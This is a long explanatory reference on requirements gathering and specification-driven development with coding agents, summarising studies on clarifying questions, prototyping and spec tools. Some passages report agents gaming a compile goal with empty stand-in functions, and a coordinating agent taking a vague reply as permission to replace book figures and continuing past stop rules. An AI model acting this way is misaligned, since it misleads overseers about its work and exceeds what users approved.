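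Even with such a specification, the agents sometimes followed the wording of a request but not its purpose. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He noticed this while reading their output and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours.

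Other faults got past the reviewers and the tests. Sumner lists 19 known regressions from the port. In one, an agent had given a storage setting a temporary value of 64, where the original used 2,048 or more. This lowered the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. Correcting a number like this takes almost no effort, but someone first has to discover that it is wrong.

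The Bun port supports the premise that agents can change existing work with little effort, at least when they have a definite target and strong checks. It is weaker evidence for changes to behaviour, because someone must also decide on the new behaviour and revise the tests.

### Fast building also keeps a specification fresh

Supporters of up-front specification can also argue from the speed of agents. A common complaint about long requirements documents is that they go out of date while the team builds. Suppose that 2% of the requirements go out of date each month. After an 18-month project, about 30% of them no longer hold. If an agent builds the program in a day, fewer than one in a thousand will be out of date when it is finished.

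This mirror argument addresses only part of the agile case. When Beck explained why waterfall projects went wrong, he wrote that users didn't know what they wanted, contradicted themselves and changed their minds. Fast building leaves users less time to change their minds before delivery, but they may still not know what they want. The specification will also keep going out of date after delivery, for as long as anybody uses the program.

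Speed alone doesn't favour either up-front specification or iterative discovery, because an agent that can quickly rebuild a program after a wrong guess can also do so from a corrected specification.

### Asking now or fixing later

A small model, which is this reference's own and uses invented numbers, shows when cheap rework should change the owner's decision. The question is whether one transfer can pay several invoices. Settling it now costs *s*, mostly the bookkeeper's time. If the owner defers the question, the agent guesses and somebody spends *v* reviewing the result. The guess is wrong with probability *p*. If it is wrong, somebody notices with probability *d* and the firm pays *r* for rework. Otherwise the firm suffers a loss *L*, perhaps because a client leaves after several unjustified reminders. The expected cost of deferring is then:

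v + p[d·r + (1 − d)·L]

Let settling the question cost £100, review £20 and an unnoticed mistake £5,000, and let the agent guess wrong 30% of the time. Rework costs £600 if a developer does it and £6 if an agent does. Deferring the question then costs:

| Chance of noticing a wrong guess | Rework costs £600 | Rework costs £6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | £332 | £172 |
| 99% | £213 | £37 |

If the firm has a 90% chance of noticing a wrong guess, making rework a hundred times cheaper roughly halves the cost of deferring, but paying £100 to ask is still better. Almost all the remaining cost comes from mistakes that nobody notices, and a faster agent doesn't reduce that cost. At 99%, the same fall in price makes deferring better. Even if rework were free, the firm would have to notice about 95% of wrong guesses before deferring paid off.

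Speed still matters when detection is good, because it makes rework cheaper. If rework costs £600, deferring costs £200 even if somebody notices every mistake, so the owner should always ask. Deferring is the better choice only if rework is cheap and enough mistakes are noticed.

A 95% chance of noticing is a lot to expect from one check. Boehm and Basili report that peer reviews, in which colleagues inspect each other's work, catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of about 60%. In the model, deferring costs £621 at a 60% catch rate and £127 at 93%, even with an agent doing the rework. But a bookkeeper using a tool may notice different things from an engineer reading code, and several kinds of check together should catch more than one kind alone.

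The size of the possible loss matters as much as the chance of missing the mistake. If an unnoticed mistake costs £500 instead of £5,000, deferring costs £37 even with a 90% chance of detection. The owner can therefore let the agent guess how to sort the list of open invoices, but should ask about combined transfers before building.

The model favours specification by assuming that £100 always buys the right answer. Suppose instead that the bookkeeper's answer about how clients pay is wrong one time in ten, and that the bookkeeper reviews the tool either way. If the review catches 90% of errors and rework costs £6, asking first costs £171 and deferring costs £172, so specifying first has almost no advantage.

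## Finding requirements by asking, using and prototyping

In the model, asking the bookkeeper cost £100 and produced an answer. For some requirements, though, nobody at the firm has an answer yet, and finding one takes a prototype or a period of real use.

Some requirements are in the request, such as the list of open invoices. The customer knows others but hasn't mentioned them, such as the need to handle a client who pays two invoices with one transfer. Drafting the request brings out some of these, and a good question can bring out more.

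Customers recognise other requirements only when they see a version of the product. The bookkeeper may realise only after seeing a first version that checking a match requires the bank's payment reference to appear beside the invoice.

Using the software also creates requirements. The bookkeeper used to match payments once a week, and reminders went out afterwards, so a payment a day or two late had usually arrived by then. With a tool that runs every morning, the owner starts sending reminders daily, and some reach clients whose transfers are still on the way. The firm now needs a waiting period before reminders go out. A far-sighted analyst might have predicted this, but the bookkeeper couldn't have reported it, because the old routine had never caused the problem.

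### Building changes the specification

Programmers also learn things while building that change what the specification should contain. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), Swartout and Balzer argued against requiring a complete specification before implementation begins. They pointed out that the available technology may have limits. If a programmer stores a growing pile of items in a fixed-size array, the pile can't outgrow the array, and the specification may have to change to allow for this. An implementation may also suggest an improvement. A programmer who uses an existing pattern-matching routine for an editor's search command may find that it handles wild cards (symbols that stand for any text) and decide to offer them to users.

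The invoice tool could run into such a limit. If the bank's file cuts off payment references after 18 characters, someone has to decide what happens when two invoices share the same first 18. The firm could have discovered the cutoff by looking at a bank file, but only if it had known that the length of references mattered.

In *Weaving together requirements and architectures*, Nuseibeh (2001) proposed a "twin peaks" model, in which a team develops the requirements and the architecture (the overall structure of the program) together, going back and forth between them. He argued that starting with the requirements produces artificially frozen documents, and that an architecture settled first restricts users and resists later changes. He meant the model partly for customers whose attitude is "I'll know it when I see it", which he abbreviated as IKIWISI. But he still wanted the team to identify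 the core requirements, because a stable architecture depends on them.

Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process* (1986), accepted that nobody derives software step by step from a statement of requirements, but still defended writing the documents that such a process would produce. They gave seven reasons why the ideal process never happens. Customers don't know exactly what they want and can't tell developers everything they do know. Many details come up only during implementation. Outside events change the task, people make mistakes, and designers sometimes start a project to try out a favourite idea.

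Parnas and Clements advised teams to "fake it" by following the ideal process as closely as they can and writing the documents it would have produced. After a change, the team should rewrite the documents as if the change had been part of the original design. This helps maintainers, who need to know how the program is supposed to work now. Parnas and Clements also thought that looking for the facts before coding would reduce backtracking, even if the search was bound to miss some.

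They wanted a requirements document to mark where information is still missing and to list likely changes. Otherwise, programmers who don't know the customer's business will settle requirements by accident while designing the program. An agent with a one-sentence request is in the same position. A marked gap would at least give it something to ask about, but most requests don't mark their gaps, so the agent has to find them.

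### How much agents recover by asking

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps coding agents to ask a few questions. They took 500 real reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent changes an existing Python program and is graded by running the program's tests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, condensed each report into a summary that was meant to be too vague for an agent to solve the problem. The agents worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary plus up to three exchanges with a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user; it had the full report and was instructed to say when it didn't know something.

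When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could ask questions, it solved 89% as many issues as it did with the full reports. Two older Anthropic models reached up to 80%, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1, reached 54%. These percentages overstate the benefit of asking, because agents can solve some issues from the summary alone. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which few customers could tell a developer. The agents also didn't have to decide whether to ask, because their instructions said that details were missing and that they should ask for them.

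*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on larger jobs. Its 100 tasks are based on real commissions from the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some working files, questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses, and then builds the software without further help. A separate model checks the client's replies before the agent sees them. The agent succeeds only if its software passes every acceptance test.

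OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models and completed 67% of the tasks. For two inexpensive models, the researchers also measured success without any questions and success with the complete requirements:

| Model | No questions | Questions before building | Complete requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking therefore recovered 62% of the loss for Luna and just over half for Flash. Even with the complete requirements, both models failed at least a quarter of the tasks, so better questions alone would not have prevented every failure.

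Much of the remaining loss probably comes from questions that the agents never asked. They could ask as many as they wanted, but when they chose to stop, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. The simulated client answered what it was asked and volunteered little, so a talkative real client might have explained more. Agents also sometimes misunderstood the answers. When tested, they got 3% to 6% of the fully explained requirements plainly wrong.

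These results are strong evidence that asking uncovers requirements the customer already knows, but they don't show how asking compares with letting the customer try something. Li and colleagues drew the requirements from complete records of conversations between clients and freelancers, so the simulated client may know from the start what the real client worked out halfway through the job.

In the real conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. The rest came up later, but the records don't show whether the client had forgotten to mention them or had only just discovered them.

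### Noticing that something is missing

In ordinary use, agents have to notice for themselves that a request is incomplete. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave each agent either a full report or a vague summary and let it choose whether to ask questions. With a mild instruction to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the vague summaries and 8% of the full reports. When the instruction said that success depended on having all the details, those rates were 82% and 3%.

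The same encouragement didn't work on every model. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began asking about more than a third of the complete reports, and Deepseek-v2 almost stopped asking. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whichever instruction it received.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but some newer ones also ask too rarely. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran 300 sessions of simulated office work with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and their first questions came, on average, almost halfway through the work. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Li and colleagues tested still newer models, but their instructions required the models to clarify the request, so the experiment doesn't show how often those models would ask on their own.

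Training can make agents better at deciding when to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to do this, which asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one collection. Across vague and clear instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time.

The invoice tool is probably a harder case than these tests. A one-paragraph summary of a bug report with the error message removed looks incomplete even to someone who doesn't know the program, but "Match bank payments to open invoices" looks complete, and nothing in it suggests that one transfer might pay two invoices.

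### Questions that the customer can answer

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) found that an agent's success levels off as it asks more questions, while the share of questions the user can answer falls. For example, a user who reports a bug can copy an error message but probably can't say in what order the program's internal components run.

The researchers trained a small model to prefer relevant questions that users can answer, and compared it with GPT-5 on 250 vague reports. A separate coding agent solved 22.4% of the issues without questions and 41.6% with the full reports. GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per issue, which raised success to 35.6%. The trained model asked 3.0 and raised it to 36.8%. That is only three more issues than with GPT-5, so the main gain was that users had fewer questions to answer. When the researchers removed the training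 reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than not asking.

In the same study, missing error messages mattered more than missing descriptions of the expected behaviour, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. This ranking applies to repairs. The owner of the invoice tool is asking for something new and has no error message to share, so the agent mostly needs to learn the expected behaviour.

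An agent can make its questions easier to answer by first checking the material it already has. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. With the invoice tool, an agent could go through last year's bank statements, find a transfer of £1,050 that matches no single invoice, and ask the bookkeeper what it was for. The bookkeeper could answer in a few seconds. If the agent instead asked about the same requirement with "Should the system support many-to-many payment allocation?", the bookkeeper may well say no because it sounds complicated.

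### When to ask

Gulati and colleagues also tested how quickly an answer becomes less useful. They removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the agent would normally need. On tasks with online tools, agents that never learned the goal succeeded in at least one of three attempts 40% of the time. Learning the goal at the 10% mark raised this to 78%, and at the 30% mark to 50%. Learning it at the 70% mark or later did not help.

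The researchers conclude that information about input data, such as which source to use, keeps its value until about halfway through a task, but their figures for the same tasks give this little support. Providing the missing information at the 10% mark raised success from 33% to 46%, but providing it at the 30% or 50% mark raised success only to 36%. For both goals and inputs, about three-quarters of the early benefit was gone by the 30% mark.

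In code repair, by contrast, agents that learned of a missing constraint at the 10% mark did as well as agents that had known it from the start, with 81% success. Agents that learned of it at the 90% mark had 68% success, compared with 56% for those that never learned it, so about half of the benefit remained. This fits the idea that agents can redo code easily, but the experiment had only 18 versions of repair tasks, and some were so short that all five marks fell on the same step.

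The results on the large Upwork jobs are a reason to ask before building. When Li and colleagues let their two inexpensive models alternate between questions and coding, success fell from 49% to 26% for Luna and from 39% to 13% for Flash, even though alternating should have given the models more chances to get the requirements right. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused their old assumptions with the client's later corrections, but they didn't test this directly.

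If they are right, Parnas and Clements's advice should help agents too. After every answer, the customer or the agent would rewrite the specification to contain only what still applies, and the agent would work from that version instead of a long conversation full of abandoned ideas. The experiment provides less evidence about iterative discovery, because the client answered from a fixed list of requirements and did not judge a working increment.

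### Prototypes to discard and prototypes to keep

A prototype is a working version that a team builds to learn something. The team discards a throwaway prototype after learning from it, so the programmers can leave out whatever doesn't affect what they want to learn. An evolutionary prototype becomes the product, so it needs a sound structure and tests from early on. Royce's pilot version was a throwaway. Benington wished, looking back on SAGE, that the laboratory had expanded its small prototype.

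Frederick Brooks, who later chaired the Pentagon's task force, told managers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to "plan to throw one away", meaning the first version of a system, because they would end up doing so anyway. In the 1995 edition he withdrew this advice as too simple, since it assumed that a team builds an entire system in sequence and then builds it all again. By then he preferred to grow a program in increments.

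In *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984), Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt compared prototyping with writing a specification. Seven teams developed the same small application of 2,000 to 4,000 instructions, four using specifications and three using prototypes. The products performed about equally well, but the prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code and needed 45% less effort.

With so few teams, one unusually quick or slow group could account for much of the difference. Less code could also mean a simpler program or one that does less. The effort saved matters less to somebody who has an agent. The bookkeeper's time now matters more, and it depends on how many versions the bookkeeper has to try and how long each takes to check.

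*Specifying and Prototyping* (Berry and Wing, 1984) suggests that writing a specification first and building a prototype first succeed for the same reason, which is that the implementation becomes the team's second careful pass through the problem. If this is the main reason, what the customer does with the specification or prototype matters more than which one the team starts with. If an owner has one agent write a specification, approves it unread and has another agent build from it, the work has two stages, but nobody at the firm has thought the problem through.

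A team can also use both methods. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995) complained that other authors recommended this but gave little advice on how to do it. They found a more systematic answer in Boehm's 1988 spiral model, in which the team reassesses the risks in each cycle and then develops prototypes and specifications to deal with them. For the invoice tool, the owner might write down the rules for combined transfers, where a mistake could go unnoticed, and prototype the screen layout, where the bookkeeper will notice problems at once.

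### How a throwaway ends up in service

EDP Analyzer's *Developing Systems by Prototyping* (1981) observed that in data processing, unlike in engineering, the first working version often becomes the final one. This can happen without anyone deciding it.

Suppose a developer builds a throwaway version of the invoice tool to find out whether automatic matching works. It has no backups and can't handle damaged bank files, because neither affects the answer. To get a useful answer, the developer has the bookkeeper try it on real payments. It works well, and after a few weeks the bookkeeper stops updating the old spreadsheet to avoid doing the same work twice, which leaves the prototype with the firm's only up-to-date record of who has paid.

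When the developer offers to rebuild the tool properly, the owner doesn't want to pay for a program that will look just like the one they already have, and asks for automatic reminders instead. The developer adds them to the prototype, so now the reminders depend on it too. A year later a damaged file wipes out part of the ledger, and by then nobody remembers that there were never any backups.

In 1981 EDP Analyzer reported that fairly new tools had made prototyping affordable. Agents lower the cost of building both a prototype and its replacement much further, so the owner has less reason to refuse the rebuild. But the firm still has to move its records to the new version and check them. Agents may also make the need for a rebuild harder to see. They can produce polished screens in minutes, so a prototype can look finished, and an owner who got a working tool by typing one sentence may never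 have thought of it as a prototype.

The firm can avoid most of this by running the prototype on a copy of last year's data and keeping the spreadsheet as the official record until it has decided what to do. It can also follow Parnas and Clements by having the developer or agent list what is missing from the prototype. An owner who reads "no backups" on that list can still keep the prototype, but will know about the risk.

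### A question, a prototype and a month of use

For the invoice tool, each way of finding requirements would probably reveal something different:

| Requirement | A question | A prototype run on last year's data | A month of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One transfer can pay several invoices | Yes, if somebody thinks to ask | Yes, if the bookkeeper checks the matches | Only if such a transfer arrives |
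| The bank's reference appears beside each match | Unlikely | Yes, when the bookkeeper tries to check one | Yes |
| Reminders wait until payments in transit have arrived | Unlikely | No, because it sends no reminders | Yes, when clients complain |

A month of use may not reveal the quarterly combined transfer, but asking about last year's £1,050 would reveal it before anyone builds anything. The prototype is the quickest and safest way to discover the missing bank reference, since the bookkeeper needs only a few minutes with it and no client sees the result.

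Only real use is likely to reveal the need for a waiting period, but the firm can limit how much this bothers clients. If the tool shows its reminders to the bookkeeper for approval during the first month, the bookkeeper can notice that some are for clients whose payments arrived the next morning. If the tool sends them automatically, the firm will find out from annoyed clients.

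## Writing the specification first for coding agents

Much of what a bookkeeper explains to an agent in a chat disappears from view when the session ends, so neither the next agent nor a new colleague will know why the software waits three days before sending reminders. Specification-driven development is a way to keep that knowledge. A developer and an agent write down what the software must do before the agent writes any code, and they store the document with the program so that people and later agents can read it. The practice barely existed before 2025. It revives the old advice to specify first, but the agent can work directly from ordinary language and draft the document in minutes.

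### From a request to checked code

In *Spec-Driven Development*, a guide for practitioners, Piskala (2026) divides the procedure into four phases: specify, plan, implement and validate. The developer starts with a goal, such as building a tool that matches bank payments to invoices, and turns it into a requirements document with the agent's help. This document covers what the tool must do, such as allow one transfer to pay several invoices, and how to tell whether it does. A design document then covers how to build the tool, including how it stores payments. The agent breaks the design into small tasks and writes the code one task at a time. Finally, tests and human reviewers check the code against the requirements. If the code and the requirements disagree, somebody has to decide which to correct.

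Piskala wants a person to review each document before the agent moves on to the next. If the bookkeeper corrects the requirements at this point, nobody has to change the design, the tasks or the code. His example of what can go wrong otherwise is the request "Add photo sharing to my app", which leaves the agent to guess the file formats, the size limit and who may delete a photo, although four sentences of specification would settle all three.

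GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec supply templates and commands for the procedure. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared their documentation in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*:

| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What one specification covers | One change | One feature | One part of the system, with a separate specification for each change |
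| Where implementation detail belongs | Plan | Design | Design |
| Human approval | The user starts each step | Between phases | Not required |
| After the code is finished | The team decides | The team keeps the specification up to date | The tool updates the main specification and archives the change |
| Check against the specification | On request | Optional tests derived from the requirements | On request |

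Suppose the firm changes the waiting period for reminders from three days to five. In Kiro, the developer edits the existing reminder specification. Spec Kit starts a new numbered specification for the change, and the team decides whether to revise the old one too. In OpenSpec, the agent describes the change in a separate file, and the tool later merges it into the reminder specification and archives the file. Developers can look up both the current rule and its history, but an agent that searches the project may also find the old three-day rule in the archive.

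### How long the specification lasts

Piskala distinguishes three levels of specification-driven development by what happens to the specification once the code exists.

At the first level, which Piskala calls "spec-first", the specification guides the initial build, and the team may then discard it or let it go out of date. He recommends this for prototypes and features that nobody will maintain for long.

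In "spec-anchored" development, the team maintains the specification for as long as the software is in use. Whenever the software's behaviour changes, the team updates both the code and the specification, and tests based on the specification fail if the two no longer agree. Piskala considers this the best choice for most software in regular use.

At the most radical level, called "spec-as-source", people edit only the specification, and a machine generates all the code from it. Car makers already do something similar when they design control systems in the modelling program Simulink and generate C code that nobody edits by hand. The company Tessl wants to extend this approach to ordinary software.

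Piskala argues that specification and code can't diverge at this level, because the code always comes from the specification. This argument is more convincing for Simulink than for a language model, which, as he acknowledges elsewhere in the guide, can write different programs from the same text. Each time the owner regenerates the invoice tool, the agent may decide differently about anything the specification leaves open, such as which of two equally good matches to choose.

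### What developers write, and who reads it

Agarwal and colleagues also studied how people use these tools by interviewing 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released their own tool, and analysing 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Because the collection included homework, copied templates and abandoned experiments, they examined a sample of 266 repositories that had some popularity and at least ten commits (saved sets of changes) affecting specifications. OpenSpec accounts for 78.4% of the files in this sample, so the figures describe OpenSpec users better than users of other tools.

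Most of the tool makers wanted specifications to describe what to build but not how to build it, while most other users included both. To see what people write in practice, the researchers had a language model classify 1,000 documents from the sample. They estimate that 77.6% of the specifications contain implementation detail, and that in 58.2% the detail takes up a section or more.

One participant's team adds implementation detail where they think the agent has "very low capability". Others explain internal systems that the agent couldn't know about. Separating implementation detail from the rest of the specification may also be unrealistic, since building reveals requirements, as Swartout and Balzer argued in 1982. But three-quarters of the specifications with implementation detail name particular classes, functions, files or library versions. If a programmer renames a function, a specification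 that names it becomes wrong, even though the tool still does the same thing. The researchers infer that detailed specifications go out of date sooner, though they didn't measure this.

Developers mostly write specifications for new features. An estimated 82% of the sampled documents describe a new feature, and 16.5% describe a bug fix (a document can do both). Many participants skipped the procedure for small tasks, and one said an urgent repair leaves "no time" for it. Skipping it saves effort, but a quick repair can change a rule that an existing specification describes.

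Seven of the 21 participants read every specification in full. Another seven read them partially or skimmed them, and five mainly had other agents review them. Public GitHub records also show few second readers. Of the specification files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to particular lines. People may discuss specifications in meetings or private messages, which GitHub doesn't record. Still, agents drafted the specifications for nearly all the participants, and usually the tests too. If nobody reads the draft closely, an agent's assumption that each transfer pays one invoice can end up in the specification, the code and the tests, and checking them against each other won't expose it.

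### Implementation drift and specification decay

Agarwal and colleagues name two ways that code can differ from its specification. In implementation drift, the agent departs from the specification while building, so the code is wrong. For example, the agent might build a one-day wait before reminders when the document sets three days. Specification decay occurs when the code changes for good reason and nobody corrects the document, as when the firm moves to a five-day wait but the specification still gives three.

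Eight participants described drift and seven described decay. When they noticed drift, participants usually blamed their instructions or the model and made their conventions more explicit. To counter decay, they shortened their specifications or linked them to one another so that when one changed, they could find the others it affected.

Automated checks can find a disagreement between three days and five, but they can't determine which number the firm wants. Checks against written requirements are also unreliable when an agent performs them. One participant's command for comparing code with its specification worked about half the time. An agent may also accept almost any code as consistent with a vague requirement.

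Decay probably does more harm now than it did when only people read the documents. A programmer who finds an old specification may suspect that it is out of date, but an agent may simply follow it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment with 320 runs of two coding agents. When an outdated instruction file conflicted with the existing code, agents that had not been told how to handle the conflict followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Developers write instruction files to be obeyed, which makes them somewhat different from specifications, but an agent that reads an old specification could well make the same mistake and change the waiting period back to three days.

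### Whether the code gets better

Eighteen of the 21 participants told Agarwal and colleagues that specifications made agents more reliable. Participants mentioned less debugging and longer tasks that needed less supervision. But the models were improving at the same time, and the participants couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the specifications. They had also volunteered for a study of specification-driven development, so people who had tried it and given up are probably under-represented.

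The most negative account is a Reddit post by a team that compared specification-driven work with direct requests. The specification-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge for models) and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". This is only one team's report, and it doesn't prove that there was no improvement. But it is consistent with the interviews, in which people described doing more planning in the hope of less rework.

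Some participants said that writing the specification helped them in another way, by showing them what they wanted. When the agent asked questions and produced a draft, they noticed where it had misunderstood them or where they hadn't yet decided. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this may explain much of the advantage over a loose series of requests. If so, developers benefit more from stating the goal before handing over the work than from giving the agent a document, and any habit that makes people plan first should help about as much.

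This hypothesis can't be the whole explanation when the agent would otherwise lack the facts. On the Upwork jobs described earlier, agents that could neither ask questions nor see the complete requirements rarely succeeded. However clearly a client had thought about the job, the agent still needed to be told the requirements. The hypothesis is more plausible for developers who would otherwise have explained the same things in the chat, but less clearly and in a worse order.

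The researchers propose a test in which some developers write a specification and give it to the agent, others write one and withhold it, and the rest write none. They expect the first two groups to do about equally well.

### Better specifications, or better-run projects

Another way to look for a benefit is to check whether projects with better specifications also have better code. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*. They gave the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 public repositories up to three points on each of ten qualities, such as whether requirements were unambiguous and whether they could be verified. Seven of the qualities come from an international standard for requirements, and the other three mainly concern how well the documents work together.

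The researchers derived 40 practices, which they call EPIC, from the highest-scoring documents. One is to set measurable limits. For example, a network-monitoring project required results within 5 seconds for networks of up to 500 devices. Another is to mark unresolved decisions, much as Parnas and Clements advised in 1986. Most of the 15 practitioners who reviewed the framework agreed with every practice, but none tried the framework on a project of their own.

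The researchers then compared repositories with high and low scores:

| Median per repository | Lowest scores (18 or less) | Highest scores (23 or more) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Code complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 137.2 |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| Security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.092 |
| Contributors | 3 | 12.5 |

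The smaller share of bug fixes may not mean that good specifications prevent mistakes. An analysis program found almost the same density of bugs in both groups, with no statistically significant difference. The researchers counted bug fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "bugfix", so the share also depends on how people describe their work and how much other work they do. The groups did differ significantly in vulnerabilities, but vulnerabilities did not fall reliably with rising scores across the whole sample.

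Team size could also explain the associations. The last row of the table shows that the projects with the best specifications had four times as many contributors, and a larger team may both write better documents and catch more mistakes in the code. Claudino and colleagues didn't control for team size, and they present the associations as ideas for further research. They also scored only the text of the specifications, so if the invoice tool's specification precisely and consistently required each transfer to pay one invoice, it could earn a high score and still be wrong about the firm's clients.

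### A revived waterfall?

The software developer François Zaninotto objects that specification-driven development revives the waterfall. Its requirements, design, code and tests follow each other much as they do in Royce's diagram. Birgitta Böckeler, who compared Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl in 2025, doubted that one fixed workflow suits tasks of every size. A Reddit user in Agarwal and colleagues' sample similarly warned that for small changes such a tool is "too verbose" and creates too much overhead.

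Brooker answers the general charge in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, without naming Zaninotto. He is an engineer at Amazon Web Services and writes for Kiro's blog, so he has an interest in the answer. He agrees that teams rarely know all the requirements at the start and usually discover them through user feedback. He writes that "the specification is the thing being iterated on". He advises developers to specify a little, have the agent build it, and then revise the specification based on what they learn, rather than write the whole specification before building.

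Agarwal and colleagues' data partly show whether people work this way. Among the specifications that OpenSpec users are meant to keep current, 47% have only one recorded commit and the rest have changed at least once, in projects that had used such tools for less than a year. For Spec Kit and Kiro, 74% of specifications have only one commit. Across all the specification files, the share is 81.5%, but this is weaker evidence against Brooker than it seems, because many of the files are OpenSpec's archived descriptions of single changes, which nobody is supposed to revise.

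All these counts understate revision. Moving a file restarts its recorded history, and OpenSpec moves files with every completed change. Developers can also combine several edits into one commit, and a draft that went through five versions before its first commit appears to have had only one. On the other hand, a second commit may only correct a spelling mistake. The counts can't show how often people changed a requirement because of something they learned from the finished software.

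The size of the documents is better evidence against the charge. Excluding OpenSpec's change descriptions, the typical repository in the sample has 19 specifications of about 670 words each, far less than Royce demanded for a large system. Only three of the interviewed practitioners specified the whole system before writing code, sometimes over months. The others mostly worked on one change at a time, which is closer to incremental development than to a single waterfall pass.

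The charge is stronger, however, within a single change. Ten participants approved a specification and then let agents build from it with little supervision. Brooker considers this the method's most important advantage, because an agent with a clear specification can work for a long time without human involvement. But the longer it works alone, the more it builds before the bookkeeper can judge any of it. Brooker leaves that judgement to an outer loop, in which people try the result and refine the specification. His reply therefore depends on somebody running that loop, and a team can instead approve a long specification, accept the finished program and never return to either.

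Abdo and Brom's study shows that even one piece of work can be hard to settle in advance. They designed a strict procedure for Claude Code in which the user approves a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list in turn before the agent begins. They then examined the logs of nine pieces of work they had done with it. The agents had completed 288 of 581 planned tasks, and some of the work was still in progress.

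While the agents were carrying out approved tasks, Abdo and Brom repeatedly asked for changes that weren't on the list. Their procedure had no rule for accepting such requests. The coordinating agent sometimes wrote a numbered amendment for them to approve and sometimes just made the change. In one case, it asked whether to keep the original figures in a book chapter or replace them, and took a vague reply as permission to replace them. Abdo and Brom later had to order the figures restored.

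The agents that carried out individual tasks mostly changed only the files they were supposed to. The coordinating agent was less dependable. It ran and judged its own checks, and when it had to decide whether a rule required it to stop, it usually continued. An approval step is therefore a weak safeguard if it is only an instruction to the model.

This was a small study of people using a procedure they had invented. It had no comparison group, and Claude Code analysed logs it had written itself. Five of the nine pieces of work were books, a research dossier or a paper, not software. But the inventors had every reason to follow their procedure, and they still changed their minds halfway through.

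They suggest having the user approve an amendment to the specification before the agent acts on such a request, and having ordinary software run the checks and enforce the stops. Neither idea has been tested yet. If the bookkeeper remembered combined transfers while the agent was building the invoice tool, the agent would pause, the owner would approve a new line in the specification, and the agent would revise the remaining tasks before continuing.

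## Experiments comparing complete specifications with step-by-step requests

A customer who expects to change the specification halfway through could skip most of it and ask for one feature at a time. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* introduces FeatureLoop, a benchmark that compares this approach with a complete specification on the same jobs. Agents succeeded more often when they received the requirements a few at a time, but this way of working also gave them other advantages.

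### The same software, delegated in three ways

FeatureLoop has 61 tasks from 34 public code repositories. Each starts from a real version of an existing program and builds on requests people had posted publicly. Tasks have two to eight stages, and more than half have only two. At each stage, the agent has to keep everything requested earlier working. In one task, the agent extends the drawing program Excalidraw. The user asks for a menu that grows a diagram from a selected shape, then for an arrow joining each new shape to the old one, then for the arrow to reroute when somebody drags a shape. Later requests add shape conversion, blur effects and clipping.

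Twelve recent models attempted every task in three ways, for a total of 2,196 runs:

- **Complete requirements:** the agent receives the whole specification and works in one session.
- **Progressive requests:** the agent receives an opening request, and a simulated user asks for the next piece after each response but doesn't report faults.
- **Progressive requests with failure reports:** the user also describes what isn't working, up to twice per stage, before moving on.

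A run succeeds only if every requirement works at the end and the agent hasn't broken what the original program did.

| | Complete requirements | Progressive requests | With failure reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

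All twelve models did better with progressive requests than with complete requirements, and better still with failure reports added. The pattern was less consistent across programming languages. On the nine TypeScript tasks, progressive requests alone lowered success slightly, from 12.0% to 10.2%.

### More turns and a very good customer

An agent given the complete requirements had one session. With progressive requests, the agent returned to the work a little over twice on average, and with failure reports it returned between four and five times. Average use per run was 6.9 million tokens with complete requirements, 12.1 million with progressive requests and 17.8 million with failure reports. The researchers didn't test an agent that had the complete requirements and could also use further sessions to check its work, so they can't separate the benefit of staging from the benefit of extra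 effort.

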